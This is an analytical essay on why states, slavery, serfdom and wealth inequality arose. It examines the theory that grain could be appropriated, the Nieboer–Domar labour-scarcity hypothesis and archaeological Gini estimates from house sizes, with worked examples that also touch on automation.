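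The exchange of crops after 1492 provides a stronger test because it changed which crops farmers could grow but not their land. Before then, the Americas had cassava, white potatoes and sweet potatoes, but maize was their only major cereal. The Old World had the other major cereals, and yams were its only important root crop in the data. The exchange changed the advantage of cereals over roots almost everywhere, by amounts that depended on the local climate.

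Mayshar and colleagues followed 151 territories, defined by modern borders, every 50 years from 1000 to 1950. A territory scored 0 if it had no authority above the tribe, 0.75 for a chiefdom and 1 for a state. Comparing each territory with itself over time removes the influence of permanent features such as latitude or coastline. A one-standard-deviation increase in the advantage of cereals raised the score by 0.19, or by 0.27 after allowing for land productivity. That is roughly the difference between a chiefdom and a state. Land productivity had an effect of −0.16, with a standard error of 0.14. Before 1500, territories that would later gain a lot from the Columbian Exchange followed the same trend as those that would gain little.

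The timing of the effect raises a doubt, though. Most of it appears in the sixteenth century, but according to the paper, farmers in Europe and Africa adopted American crops only in the seventeenth, and new crops can't explain changes that came before farmers planted them. In the Americas, Old World cereals arrived with European conquerors, who also brought their own forms of government. Leaving out periods when territories were colonies or protectorates reduces the effect by about a third, and the main result holds without the years from 1500 to 1750, so conquest probably doesn't explain the whole effect.

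The sweet potato reached New Guinea in the seventeenth century and soon became the staple, which raised yields but left food hard to seize. Population grew, and people could slaughter more pigs at communal feasts, but the highlands remained divided among warring tribes. By contrast, some Native Californians who began to dry and store salmon moved into permanent villages and developed more complex societies without farming. The two cases suggest that the deciding factor is whether people store their food, and that cereals are only the most common stored food. The Inca, who freeze-dried potatoes as well as growing maize, may also fit this pattern.

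Grain storage can also lead to hierarchy without a predatory ruler. A village may need a leader to manage a shared granary or to organise its defence against raiders. Grain is also easy to trade, and merchants want someone to keep order. Mayshar and colleagues accept that their statistics cannot separate these explanations from taxation.

### Why Seshat gives a different answer

*Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity* used Seshat data to test 17 possible causes. One variable represented this theory, coded 1 if a society's main source of carbohydrate was a cereal and 0 if it was a root crop. Its only effect in the best models was negative and not significant, whereas farm yields had a positive effect. Mayshar and colleagues found the opposite on both points.

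The findings on cereals may conflict partly because of the cases studied. Every large farming state that Mayshar and colleagues know of relied on cereals, so reliance on cereals can't explain why some of these states grew larger than others. Grain may also have helped chiefdoms become states but made little difference afterwards, and Seshat's average over all stages of growth would largely hide this effect. But grain should still have helped the smaller polities in Seshat, and the test found no sign of this.

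The results on productivity are easier to reconcile, because the two teams measured different things. Mayshar and colleagues estimated what land could produce with rain and simple methods. Seshat's researchers estimated what farmers actually harvested as their tools and crops improved. Egypt and southern Iraq get little rain, so the first measure understates how much food their early states could grow with river water. The second may overstate how productive farming would have been without a state, since a well-run state can help its farmers grow more. Seshat's researchers found that more developed government predicted somewhat higher yields a century later, the only case of mutual causation they detected. It is therefore possible that naturally fertile land did little to create states, while improvements in farming helped existing states grow.

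### Which came first?

In *State formation across cultures and the role of grain, intensive agriculture, taxation and writing* (2025), Christopher Opie and Quentin Atkinson placed 868 cultures on a family tree of the world's languages. Peoples who speak related languages usually share ancestors, so the tree can be used to estimate which customs those ancestors had. They then used a statistical model to estimate how often each trait appeared or disappeared along the branches. If states arose more often on branches that already had grain than on those without it, grain probably came first. The method also addresses Galton's problem, because a trait that ten peoples inherited from one ancestor counts as a single change.

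The two researchers found that grain probably came before the state, and that societies with grain were more likely to develop taxation later. Writing was more likely to appear in societies that already raised taxes, which fits the idea that officials invented or adopted it to keep tax records. But intensive farming, meaning the use of irrigation and fertiliser, was as likely to be a result of state formation as a cause, according to *The real reason states first emerged thousands of years ago*, their summary for general readers.

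This supports Mayshar and colleagues on the order of events, using a method that does not depend on their instrument. It also helps explain why high yields and large states go together in other data. But the model assumes that peoples mostly inherit their institutions along with their language, whereas many acquired a state by conquest or copied one from unrelated neighbours. Opie and Atkinson also warn that some samples are small and that their results do not prove cause and effect.

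### Shifting rivers in ancient Iraq

Grain may have funded governments without being the reason people had them. In *The origins of government and the state* (Broadstreet), Leander Heldring divides theories of the state into two groups. In the first, which includes those of Hobbes and Locke, government gives people something they can't provide for themselves. In the second, it exists to extract wealth for an elite. The two are hard to tell apart because rich farmland gives rulers something to take and farmers something worth organising to protect.

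*The Economic Origins of Government* (Allen, Bertazzini and Heldring, 2023) examines a case in which the theories make opposite predictions. The rivers of southern Iraq sometimes changed course. Farmers beside a river could water their fields privately, but after it moved away they needed public canals, which required many households to work together. The dry land also produced little that anyone could seize. Losing a river should therefore have made a government less likely to form if governments arose to extract wealth, and more likely if they arose to organise cooperation.

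The archaeological record favours cooperation as the explanation for the first states. After a river moved away, states formed, people dug canals and communities paid tribute. Allen and his co-authors conclude that the first governments coordinated the work of extended households. Because rulers did not control where the rivers moved, this is better evidence of causation than a comparison between societies with different crops, though it comes from a single region.

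The study conflicts with the narrower claim that governments first appeared wherever there was most to take, but it doesn't refute the theory about grain. Southern Iraq's farmers already grew cereals, so the study can't show whether a state would have formed without them. Mayshar and colleagues also make no assumption about rulers' motives. In their account, stored grain attracts bandits, farmers want protection, and the same grain funds it. Tribute may have been a fee for maintaining the canals, or it may have been coerced, since whoever controls a canal can cut off the water of anyone who refuses to pay.

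That threat works only if people have nowhere better to go. *The Origins of States*, a blog post, reports on research by David Schönholzer and Seshat's Pieter François, who find that the type of crop did not determine where states arose. States were more likely to form in rich environments that people could not easily leave. If so, food that is easy to seize may matter most when farmers would also do badly elsewhere. A fertile valley surrounded by desert meets both conditions, which is one reason it is hard to credit its crops alone with producing a state.

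### Income from a few fixed assets

In the appropriability theory, hierarchy depends on how easily others can seize what people produce, not on how much they produce or how valuable their labour is. If most income came from a few large, visible and fixed assets, such as mines, oil fields or computing centres, whoever controlled the sites could collect revenue with few officials and without searching millions of homes. The theory predicts that power would become more concentrated, even if total output stayed the same. Rivals would have more reason to fight over the sites, and the owners would want protection, which they could easily pay for from the income. Ordinary people could no longer keep their income out of reach as the potato growers did, unless they had another source that was hard to find or carry away.

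The evidence from Iraq suggests that the number of people needed to build and run the assets would also matter. Canals required the work of many households, who could refuse to dig. If a handful of people could build and run the assets, a ruler would have less need to win everyone else's cooperation.

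## Slavery and serfdom where labour is scarce

Someone who needs workers can pay them enough to stay or use force to stop them leaving. According to the Nieboer–Domar hypothesis, force is most tempting where land is plentiful and people are few, because free workers cost most there. The hypothesis takes its name from H. J. Nieboer, a Dutch scholar who published a book on it in 1900, and Evsey Domar, an economist who revived it in 1969. Unlike the theory about grain, it rests on the value of labour.

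### Free land, free peasants and idle landowners

Domar (1969), in *The Causes of Slavery*, developed the idea from Russian history. From the late fifteenth century Moscow's rulers fought long wars and needed more soldiers than their taxes could support, so they gave these men estates and expected them to live off the peasants there. But the peasants were still free to leave. Conquests along the Volga opened up better land from the 1550s, and great nobles offered privileges and protection to peasants who would leave smaller landowners. The government gradually restricted the right to move. By the middle of the seventeenth century the peasants were serfs, who had to stay with a landowner and work for him.

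Domar argues that if anyone can start a farm on good empty land, nobody will work for a landowner for less than they could grow for themselves, and a landowner who pays that much has nothing left. Giving landowners legal title to all the land changes little as long as peasants can move, because owners who are short of workers will bid up wages.

It follows that free land, free peasants and landowners who do not work can never all exist together, although any two of them can. The northern United States had free land and free farmers, but no large class living on rents. Russia after 1650 had plenty of land and many landowners, so its peasants were not free. By about 1300, population growth had made land scarce in western Europe, and lords could collect rent from it while serfdom declined. This strict version of the argument has exceptions in practice, because an owner with unusually good land,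 equipment or skill can pay the full free wage and still make a profit.

Free land doesn't produce serfdom by itself, because someone has to stop peasants from leaving and stop other landowners from taking them in. Domar treated this as a government decision that his theory did not explain. He also accepted that serfdom could outlast the labour shortage that had led to it, or begin without one. So he expected a correlation between free land and forced labour, with exceptions.

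### A worked example

Suppose that a free worker on empty land grows 30 sacks of grain a year and needs 10 to live. A landowner would have to pay him all 30. If the owner can hold him by force, the worker tries less hard and grows only 24, which is four-fifths as much. The owner spends 10 sacks on his food and 4 on guarding him, and keeps 10. In general, force pays if

bound worker's output − food − guarding > free worker's output − free wage

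On empty land the right-hand side is zero, because the wage takes the whole output.

Once the population has grown until the land is full, another worker adds only 12 sacks, because others already farm the best fields, and the wage falls to 12. A bound worker would add 9.6 sacks and still cost 14. The owner is better off hiring free workers and living on the rent from his land, which has become valuable. Domar writes that slaves in such a society become free "provided they stay poor".

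Next, suppose that a machine can do everything a free worker does, and that owners can buy as many machines as they like. They will keep adding machines until the empty land is full and one more machine adds only as much output as it costs to run. From then on, no owner will pay a worker more than the machine costs. The table shows, in sacks per year, what happens as machines get cheaper if the cost of guarding stays the same.

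| Situation | Free worker adds, and earns | Bound worker adds | Food and guarding | Owner's gain from force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty land, no machines | 30 | 24 | 14 | 10 |
| Full land, no machines | 12 | 9.6 | 14 | −4.4 |
| Machine costs 20 | 20 | 16 | 14 | 2 |
| Machine costs 15 | 15 | 12 | 14 | −2 |
| Machine costs 8 | 8 | 6.4 | 14 | −7.6 |

When the machine costs 15 sacks, coercion is no longer profitable, but free workers still earn more than they need to live. When it costs 8 sacks, the machine is cheaper than a worker's food. No owner gains by forcing him to work, and none will pay him a wage he can live on. If he refuses to work, the owner loses nothing. The motive to coerce him and his bargaining power both came from the value of his work, so both disappear. He could still live off his own land if he had any, but only while others respected his claim to it.

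Machines might also make guarding cheaper. If guarding cost nothing, forced labour would be profitable again with the machine at 15 sacks, because the bound worker would add 12 sacks and eat 10. With the machine at 8 sacks, forced labour would still lose money, even if the bound worker worked as hard as a free man.

All this assumes that the machine replaces the worker completely. Eli Whitney's cotton gin, invented in 1793, separated cotton fibre from the seeds, but people still had to plant and pick the cotton. Domar notes that the gin greatly increased the profits from slavery.

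### Tests across many societies

Nieboer's *Slavery as an Industrial System* dealt mainly with small-scale societies. He distinguished peoples with "open" resources, where anyone could get land, from those with "closed" resources, where the land already had owners. He claimed that slavery and serfdom could exist only among the first group, and that workers who depended on wages existed only among the second. Domar reports that Nieboer checked this against a mass of anthropological and historical data and was satisfied with the results. But Nieboer exempted simple societies of hunters and fishers, which often had open land. Including those without slaves would have weakened the correlation.

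Later comparisons gave the idea less support. In *A Comparative Study Of Slave Societies* (1977), the economist Frederic Pryor used a worldwide sample of 60 non-industrial societies at different levels of economic development. He found that the older theories explained the presence of slavery poorly, and proposed explanations based on family structure and politics.

The sociologist Orlando Patterson published a critique of the hypothesis in the same year, cited in the encyclopedia article *Slavery and Involuntary Servitude*. For his later book *Slavery and Social Death*, Patterson selected about sixty slaveholding societies from the Standard Cross-Cultural Sample, according to a review in The New York Review of Books. Researchers can use such a sample to study how slavery varied, but to test why only some societies had it, they also need societies without it.

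Fenske (2011), in *Does land abundance explain African institutions?*, used 1,040 societies from the Ethnographic Atlas that have data on slavery. He matched each society to a map and estimated its population density at the time ethnographers described it. Slavery was more common at intermediate densities than at either extreme.

The decline at high densities fits Domar's argument. The cost of guarding could explain the low figure for the emptiest places, which seems to contradict that argument. In the worked example, a guard could grow 30 sacks on his own farm, so an owner would have to pay him about that much. If he can watch ten workers, his pay adds 3 sacks to the cost of each. If people live so far apart that he can watch only one, his pay exceeds everything the worker grows.

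The pattern is weaker evidence than the number of societies suggests. Fenske stresses that the same features of geography affect both population and institutions. Slavery was also more common in hotter, more rugged and more malarial places, even when he compared only societies within the same broad region. In a separate draft of the paper, Fenske (2012) found that a model based on land and population could explain differences between regions but not within them. His data divide the world into only six regions, so the model's success rests on very few independent comparisons, another case of Galton's problem.

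The data have other weaknesses. Fenske describes all reconstructions of historical population as guesses, and the Atlantic slave trade began before ethnographers described the African societies in the Atlas. He concludes that his results give no theory of slavery "unqualified support".

### Why serfdom declined in the west and hardened in the east

The Black Death, the plague that struck Europe from 1348, left far more land for each surviving worker. On a simple reading of the hypothesis, lords should then have bound their peasants more tightly. They did so in much of eastern Europe over the following centuries, in what historians call the second serfdom, but serfdom declined in western Europe.

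Domar admitted that his hypothesis was "of little value" here. He considered whether English landowners had switched to sheep, which need few workers, but legal wool exports fell by 27% between 1350 and 1400. He turned instead to a political explanation. Landowners who had lost most of their peasants wanted to attract peasants from other estates, so they had reason to support free movement, and landowners as a class could not unite against it.

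Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, offer an economic explanation in which scarcity can push either way. In their model, an employer decides how much force to prepare, g, and offers the worker a contract with a wage if the work succeeds. A worker who refuses suffers harm before getting away, and ends up with

ū − g

where ū is the outside option. A worker who accepts chooses how hard to work. Effort, a, is the probability of success, and success produces x units of output that sell at price P.

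Force lets the employer offer a lower wage, because refusing has become more painful. He pays the wage only after success, so the saving is larger when success is more likely. If a threat allows him to cut the wage by 10 coins, it saves him 5 on average when the work succeeds half the time, and 9 when it succeeds nine times in ten. He therefore adds force until

cost of one more unit of force = a

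and an employer who wants more effort will also use more force. This differs from the worked example, where bound workers produced less than free ones. Acemoglu and Wolitzky think it may explain why some economic historians found high productivity among slaves in the American South. Even so, force in the model always costs workers more than it gains employers.

How much effort an employer wants depends on the gap between what success is worth to him, P × x, and the worker's outside option. When workers become scarce, both usually rise. Less output reaches the market, so its price goes up, and other employers offer workers more. The model's main condition is that scarcity increases coercion if

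rise in P × x > rise in ū

and reduces it if the inequality runs the other way. Both rises are the direct effects of scarcity, before employers respond by changing how much force they use. If a plague raises the value of a successful harvest by 10 coins and the worker's prospects elsewhere by 4, landlords coerce more. If those figures are 4 and 10, they coerce less.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that the plague greatly improved serfs' outside options in western Europe, where they could go to the towns. In the east, towns were few and weak, and strong western demand kept grain prices high. They thus answer the historian Robert Brenner, who had argued that scarcity could not explain serfdom if it led to opposite results in different places.

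Acemoglu and Wolitzky's account of Europe is plausible, but they didn't measure either effect. Without such measurements, a model that allows for both outcomes can explain whichever one occurred. The timing also fits only loosely, since Russian peasants were still free around 1550, two centuries after the plague. Some separate evidence for the price effect comes from nineteenth-century Britain, where the Master and Servant Acts let employers prosecute workers who broke their contracts. Acemoglu and Wolitzky cite work by Suresh Naidu and Noam Yuchtman, who studied sudden changes in the demand for labour under these laws and found results consistent with the price effect.

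The model also implies that each employer's use of force worsens the outside options of other employers' workers, because a worker who escapes from one coercive employer may end up with another. And if employers must pay for guards before they know whether they will find workers, scarce labour discourages coercion, because they may end up with no workers to guard. That could be another reason Fenske found less slavery in the emptiest places.

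### Eleven thousand villages in Bohemia

Comparisons between countries mix the effect of labour scarcity with the effects of differences in law and politics. *Was Domar Right?* (Klein, Ogilvie and Edwards, 2021) avoids this by comparing villages within Bohemia, now part of the Czech Republic. It uses a 1757 tax register that lists the land and households of 11,336 villages and the labour they owed to their landlords. About 84% of the villages owed some labour. The average village had 13 households and owed 27 days of human work a week, often with draft animals as well.

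Reverse causation is unlikely because Bohemian serfs needed their landlord's permission to move, and village charters, many of them medieval, fixed the number and size of farms. In a modern economy, by contrast, people would leave villages where landlords demanded too much, which would change the amount of land per household. To deal with other hidden influences, the team matched 5,199 of the villages to a register from 1654 and used land per household at that date as an instrument for land per household in 1757.

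Villages with more land per household owed more forced labour. Where land was scarcest, 10% more land per household led to almost 4% more human labour. The effect shrank as land became more plentiful, and disappeared in the 5% of villages with the most land. Including the work of draft animals makes the effect at least two and a half times as large. One suggested explanation is that landlords could easily check whether a serf had brought his oxen, but found it harder to keep track of people.

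This is the best evidence that Domar was right about the direction of the effect, at least where landlords already had the power to coerce. It can't show whether scarcity gave them that power. The result may also have another explanation. A household's labour obligation depended on its legal class, which reflected the size of its farm, and only the largest class had to bring animals. Households with larger farms may simply have owed more rent in the form of work, whether or not labour was scarce.

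The evidence on outside options is weaker. An earlier version of the study (Klein and Ogilvie 2017) concluded that serfdom was strong partly because Bohemia's towns were too weak to offer serfs an alternative. The 2021 version found almost no connection between nearby towns and forced labour. The one clear association was that villages close to the larger towns on other landlords' estates had more forced labour, not less. Towns gave landlords a market for their beer, cloth and glass, and townspeople often restricted the crafts that serfs could practise. But only 3–4% of Bohemians lived in towns of more than 5,000 people, compared with 17–19% in western Europe, so the study doesn't rule out that stronger towns helped to free serfs there.

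Bohemian landlords used forced labour mainly for unskilled tasks that were easy to watch, and paid workers to do tasks that needed care. One possible reason, based on Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, is that coercive employers have reason to use more force on workers who become more useful to them, so coerced workers have little incentive to learn the skills their employers need.

### Coercion for other purposes

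The value of labour explains coercion only when the purpose of coercion is to get work done. Acemoglu and Wolitzky cite an International Labour Organization estimate, published in 2009, of 12.3 million forced labourers worldwide. They say their model applies most directly to the 66% whom private employers coerced in farming, mining, domestic service and similar work. States coerced another 20%, mostly as soldiers, and the remaining 14% were in forced sex work. The demand for conscripts depends on military technology, so it could continue even if civilian labour lost its value.

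Owners have also kept slaves and serfs for status. Domar points out that Russian writers of the early nineteenth century ranked a landowner by how many "souls" he owned and seldom mentioned the size of his estate. He suggests that slaves might remain a mark of prestige after they had stopped being profitable. According to *The Unfree*, a review of Patterson's book in Commentary, Patterson also includes societies where slavery mattered for cultural or political reasons. In Bohemia, 16% of villages owed their landlords no labour, but the landlords still controlled where people there could live.

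Landowners may also want land without the people on it. In sixteenth-century England many replaced crops with sheep, and Thomas More complained that sheep were devouring men. A landowner who has no use for workers doesn't need to stop them leaving, but he may use force to evict them.

If the value of labour fell below the cost of feeding and guarding a worker, forced labour for profit would end by this mechanism. If that value fell below the cost of living, workers would also lose whatever they had gained by being able to leave. A partial fall could have the opposite effect. If machines replaced office workers but employers still needed people for physical work, many workers would have worse outside options while their labour was still worth taking by force. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, that combination increases coercion wherever the law allows it. Physical work is also the kind that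 landlords in Bohemia found easiest to coerce.

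## Wealth inequality measured from houses and inheritance

In Domar's argument, landowners stop needing forced labour once land is scarce, because they can live on rent. The same scarcity should widen the gap between people who own land and people who don't. Archaeologists have indeed found that wealth was usually more unequal where land or animals, rather than labour, limited what people could produce. This pattern depends on how valuable labour is compared with things people can own and leave to their children. Most of the evidence comes from the floor areas of ancient houses.

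### From floor plans to a Gini coefficient

Suppose excavators measure five houses from one period in a village, and the houses cover 20, 30, 40, 50 and 110 square metres. The average is 50. Five houses make ten pairs, and the two houses in a pair differ by 40 square metres on average. So

Gini = average difference between two houses / (2 × average size) = 40 / (2 × 50) = 0.40

If the excavators missed the largest house, they would get 0.24. They can also oversample large houses, because grand buildings survive better and attract more excavators.

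Kohler, Bogaard and Ortman (2025), in *Introducing the Special Feature on housing differences and inequality*, explain that the GINI project compares houses within a single settlement because the households there shared a climate, building materials and customs. A household might have a large house because it had good fields, held a ritual office or contained many workers, and all three count as wealth in this measure. The project has checked some results against written records. For the Greek island of Delos, the wealth Gini estimated from inscriptions is 0.51, and the Gini calculated from houses is 0.54. For the Aztec capital Tenochtitlan, the income Gini estimated from Spanish colonial documents is 0.8, and the Gini calculated from houses is 0.75.

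House size still misses much of the inequality in wealth. The size of a landlord's home doesn't reflect the tenements he owns. Enslaved people's housing is hard to identify. Herds and stored grain can keep growing after their owner has as large a house as he wants. A Gini coefficient calculated separately for each settlement also leaves out the gap between rich towns and poor villages.

Fochesato and Bowles (2026), in *Accounting for uncertainty and bias in archaeological and historical evidence*, try to correct for such problems. In places with records of both, storage space was much less equal than floor area, so they multiply house-size Ginis by 1.52 on average. The right multiplier for a particular site could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.82 to 2.14. They also add households that owned nothing and left no trace:

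corrected Gini = z + (1 − z) × measured Gini

where z is the share of such households. If they made up a tenth of the village above, its Gini would rise from 0.40 to 0.46. At Tell Bderi, a Mesopotamian settlement of the third millennium BCE, the full set of corrections raises the estimate from 0.31 to 0.71, with a range of 0.51 to 0.93.

The average correction doesn't suit every site. It would raise the figure for Delos to 0.82, far above the one from the inscriptions. House sizes are therefore more useful for comparing groups of settlements than for measuring inequality within any one of them.

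### The long delay after farming began

*Greater post-Neolithic wealth disparities in Eurasia than in North America and Mesoamerica* (2017), by Timothy Kohler and colleagues, compared house sizes at 64 sites. Inequality generally increased with farming and with the size of political units. After the Neolithic, the period of early farming, inequality became greater in Eurasia than in North America and Mesoamerica. The paper attributes this gap to the large animals that people could domesticate in Eurasia. Oxen let farmers cultivate more land, and horses later made cavalry possible.

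According to Washington State University's *Charting wealth inequality across millennia*, the spread of ox farming eventually created a class of landless peasants. The account compares the highest Gini coefficient from the ancient Old World, 0.59, with a modern figure of 0.80 for the United States. This comparison probably makes the ancient world look too equal, because house sizes tend to understate wealth inequality.

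The GINI project then assembled a much larger sample. In *Economic inequality is fueled by population scale, land-limited production, and settlement hierarchies*, Kohler, Bogaard and colleagues (2025) analyse 47,019 houses at 1,173 sites. They date each site by the number of years since farming became common in its area.

| Time since farming became common | Sites | Average Gini |
|---|---|---|
| Before farming, or without it | 121 | 0.22 |
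| Up to 1,500 years | 367 | 0.25 |
| 1,500 to 3,000 years | 335 | 0.33 |
| 3,000 to 4,500 years | 241 | 0.34 |
| More than 4,500 years | 103 | 0.37 |

Inequality hardly changed for the first 1,500 years, so farming alone can't have caused the later rise. Some of the increase may reflect changes in the sample, because the rows cover different places. About a third of the sites in the middle row are in Central Mexico, two-thirds of those in the next row are in Britain, and the last row has no American sites.

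Comparisons between types of settlement are more informative. Small settlements outside any larger system had an average Gini of about 0.25 or less, with or without farming. Nearly all the increase in inequality occurred in settlements that were part of a hierarchy, such as villages grouped around a town. Kohler and colleagues score each settlement by adding the number of levels in its hierarchy to its own level, so an isolated hamlet scores 2 and a capital at the top of four levels scores 8. Inequality tended to be higher in settlements with higher scores and in those where land limited farm production. In the few thousand years before large empires arose, large settlements had Ginis about 0.10 higher than small ones.

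One explanation is that capitals gave some households access to trade, tribute and political influence, and that families who moved there left behind neighbours who had expected them to share. But the statistics compare sites at single dates, so they can't show whether hierarchy made wealth unequal or rich families built the hierarchy. The full model accounts for about a third of the variation.

The larger sample also suggests that part of the gap the 2017 paper found may reflect how long each region had been farming. The project's American sites end at the European conquest, about 4,000 years after farming became common there, while its Asian sites continue for roughly another 4,000 years.

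### Labour-limited and land-limited farming

The delay makes sense if inequality depended on scarce land, because a growing population takes a long time to fill the land. Bogaard, Fochesato and Bowles developed this idea in a 2019 paper, which the University of Oxford's *Roots of inequality traced back to Neolithic ox-drawn plows* summarises. They distinguish labour-limited farming, where land is plentiful and a household's harvest depends on how many workers it has, from land-limited farming, where workers are plentiful and the harvest depends on land or other property, such as oxen.

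An invented example shows how draught animals could turn one kind of farming into the other. A family with hoes can tend 2 hectares, each yielding 1,000 kilograms of grain. It would gain little from owning 10 hectares, because its neighbours have their own land and no reason to work for it. With a team of oxen, the family can plough all 10 hectares. It tends them less carefully and gets only 600 kilograms from each, but its total harvest rises from 2,000 kilograms to 6,000. The family now has a reason to acquire more land, and a neighbour who loses his land must work for others, mainly at harvest time. In Conversable Economist's *Interview with Samuel Bowles* (2024), Bowles calls the ox-drawn plough the robot of its age because it displaced labour.

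Even without draught animals, land can become the limit on production if people invest in terraces, drainage or irrigation. The Inca used forced and resettled workers on such land. Bogaard, Cruz and colleagues (2025), in *Labor, land, and the global dynamics of economic inequality*, count forced workers as property, like oxen, because an owner can accumulate them and pass them on. Wealth can therefore be unequal even where land is empty, if some people can own others.

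Bogaard and colleagues classified sites in the GINI database and compared their house sizes. The table gives the results for the five regions with the most sites; the world figures also include Africa and Oceania.

| Region | Labour-limited sites | Average Gini | Land-limited sites | Average Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 191 | 0.24 | 194 | 0.35 |
| Asia | 212 | 0.25 | 53 | 0.42 |
| South America | 35 | 0.24 | 19 | 0.49 |
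| North America | 276 | 0.23 | 2 | 0.38 |
| Mesoamerica | 1 | 0.28 | 154 | 0.42 |
| World | 734 | 0.24 | 442 | 0.39 |

Europe, Asia and South America provide the best tests because they have a reasonable number of both kinds of site. Land-limited sites were clearly less equal in all three, and the project's patchier data on storage space show the same contrast. Land-limited sites in the Americas were also at least as unequal as those in Eurasia, so draught animals weren't necessary for high inequality, though they may have made it last. Land-limited farming tended to disappear where it relied on human labour alone, but in Eurasia it persisted and inequality rose over time.

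The classification may be a weakness. Experts based it on plant remains, animal bones, fieldworks and, in some places, texts. Some of the texts record rich households lending oxen to sharecroppers, which is evidence of inequality. Where such records decided the classification, the result is partly circular.

Another difficulty for the theory that ploughing with animals increased inequality comes from a GINI paper by Kerig and colleagues, summarised by Kohler, Bogaard and Ortman. It covers the 4,000 years around the introduction of draught animals, when inequality fell slightly in most regions. Early farmers may have used cattle to help cultivate small plots long before specialised plough teams took over large fields. If so, the theory could still be right, but archaeologists would need to test it by finding out when the specialised teams appeared, since the date of the first working ox would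 be of little use.

Bowles thinks lasting inequality required more than the plough. Bowles and Fochesato (2024), in *The Origins of Enduring Economic Inequality*, argue that high inequality appeared occasionally in early western Eurasia but did not last until about 5,000 years ago. In their account, a culture of "aggressive egalitarianism" held it back. *The Origin & Future of Economic Inequality* (Bowles, 2026) describes egalitarian customs including public meals, communal stores and the destruction of productive property so that nobody could inherit it. New farming methods then made property more valuable relative to labour, while early states and slavery helped owners keep it.

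### How inheritance builds inequality

Property matters in this theory partly because parents can pass it on. In *Intergenerational Wealth Transmission and the Dynamics of Inequality in Small-Scale Societies*, Borgerhoff Mulder, Bowles, Hertz and colleagues (2009) measured how closely children's wealth resembled their parents' in 21 historical and contemporary populations. They distinguished material wealth, such as land and livestock; embodied wealth, such as strength and skill; and relational wealth, such as the size of someone's social network.

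Wealth passed strongly from parents to children among herders and small-scale farmers, whose populations were at least as unequal as the most unequal modern industrial economies. Transmission was weak among foragers and horticulturalists, who grow crops in small plots, and inequality among them was about as low as in the most equal industrial countries. Gurven, Borgerhoff Mulder and colleagues (2010) studied the horticulturalists in *Domestication Alone Does Not Lead to Inequality* and suggested that inequality may also require scarce resources that owners can defend.

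Borgerhoff Mulder and colleagues use a model in which inequality eventually settles at a level that depends on inheritance. Measure each family's wealth on a logarithmic scale, as its distance from the average. Then

child's wealth = β × parents' wealth + shock

where β is the transmission rate and the shock is good or bad luck unrelated to the parents' wealth. If parents have twice the average wealth and β is 0.2, their children can expect to have 15% more than average, and their grandchildren 3% more. If β is 0.8, the figures are 74% and 56%.

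Each generation inherits β² of the variance in its parents' wealth and adds the variance of its own shocks. Inequality stops changing when

long-run variance = shock variance / (1 − β²)

The table assumes a shock variance of 0.2. It also assumes that wealth is lognormally distributed, so that the variance of log wealth can be converted into a Gini coefficient.

| Transmission rate β | Long-run variance | Gini |
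|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 1.05 | 0.53 |

Raising the inheritance rate from 0.2 to 0.6 adds only 0.06 to the Gini, but raising it from 0.6 to 0.9 adds 0.22. If the rate reached 1, inequality would grow without limit. Moderate differences in inheritance therefore can't explain a large gap between two societies unless their shocks also differ. The shocks may well differ, since disease can kill a whole herd but a hunter rarely loses all his skill at once.

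*Pastoralism and Intergenerational Wealth Transmission* (2010) suggests three reasons why herders' children resemble their parents so closely in wealth. Parents leave them animals, rich families tend to marry one another, and a large herd may be easier to increase or defend than a small one. The model counts more than bequests as transmission, including cases where a parent and child are both rich because they live in the same fertile valley. The comparison between types of economy covers only 21 populations, so it is suggestive but not precise.

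### Large cities with similar houses

Feinman, Quequezana, Green and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing grand narratives of economic inequality across time*, argue that neither growth nor hierarchy made high inequality inevitable. In the GINI data, the number of levels in a polity's hierarchy accounts for only 16% of the variation in Ginis, or 27% at sites with at least 50 measured houses. Population is also a weak predictor. The most unequal sites were in large, hierarchical polities, but other sites in such polities, including Athens, Teotihuacan in Mexico and Mohenjo-daro in the Indus valley, had houses of fairly similar size.

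The team thinks differences in government caused much of the difference in inequality. Regional experts scored each polity as more collective or more autocratic in its leadership, political economy and architecture. A measure that combines autocracy with hierarchy accounts for 42% of the variation in inequality at sites with at least 50 houses. Of 29 collectively governed capitals in polities with three or more levels of hierarchy, only two were more unequal than expected for an autocratic capital of the same rank.

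This is good evidence that large cities could be fairly equal, but weaker evidence that collective government made them so. Kohler, Bogaard and Ortman note that the simple difference in Ginis between collective and autocratic sites isn't statistically significant by the usual standards. Counting architecture as a sign of autocracy could also create part of the difference, since a palace might raise both the autocracy score and the Gini. And widely shared wealth may have helped collective government survive.

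All eight capitals with Ginis above 0.75, including Babylon, Assur and Knossos, were in regions with herd animals and metals. Feinman and colleagues point out that rulers could accumulate both without depending heavily on workers. They claim that these resources helped rulers grow rich where institutions allowed it, not that animals or metals caused inequality by themselves.

### Did only violence reduce inequality?

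In *The Great Leveler* (2017), Walter Scheidel argues that only violent shocks have greatly reduced inequality: mass warfare, revolution, state collapse and deadly epidemics. Some archaeological evidence fits this argument. Kohler documented four periods of rising inequality among the ancient Pueblo people of the American Southwest, and *The roots of inequality* (2017) reports that each ended in violence and greater equality. House sizes in England also became more equal after Roman rule ended in about 410 CE.

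But collapse didn't always reduce inequality. When Teotihuacan declined in about 600 CE, inequality in Central Mexico rose, according to Feinman and colleagues. Their sample is too small for a full test, and the case doesn't refute Scheidel, who can accept that some disasters fail to reduce inequality. A peaceful reduction would be a more direct objection, and Mohenjo-daro may be an example. The Independent Media Institute's *Building Fairer Cities* (2026) describes research that found inequality there falling as the citizens prospered, although one city's houses can't show how often this happened.

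Iron may be another exception. Kohler and colleagues found lower inequality where people smelted iron, after allowing for differences in hierarchy and land use. Cheap iron tools may have helped poorer farmers produce more, which would be a peaceful cause. Alternatively, cheap iron weapons may have let rulers raise larger armies, whose soldiers could then demand a greater share of the wealth. The second explanation is closer to Scheidel's, although his modern cases also involve wartime taxes on the rich, which are a different mechanism.

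Violence and disease may have reduced inequality partly by making workers scarce. Bogaard and colleagues list early Saxon England among the places where labour-limited farming returned. If land was plentiful again, Domar's argument implies higher wages and lower rents. In that case, violence and disease reduced inequality by raising the value of labour.

### When owned capital limits output

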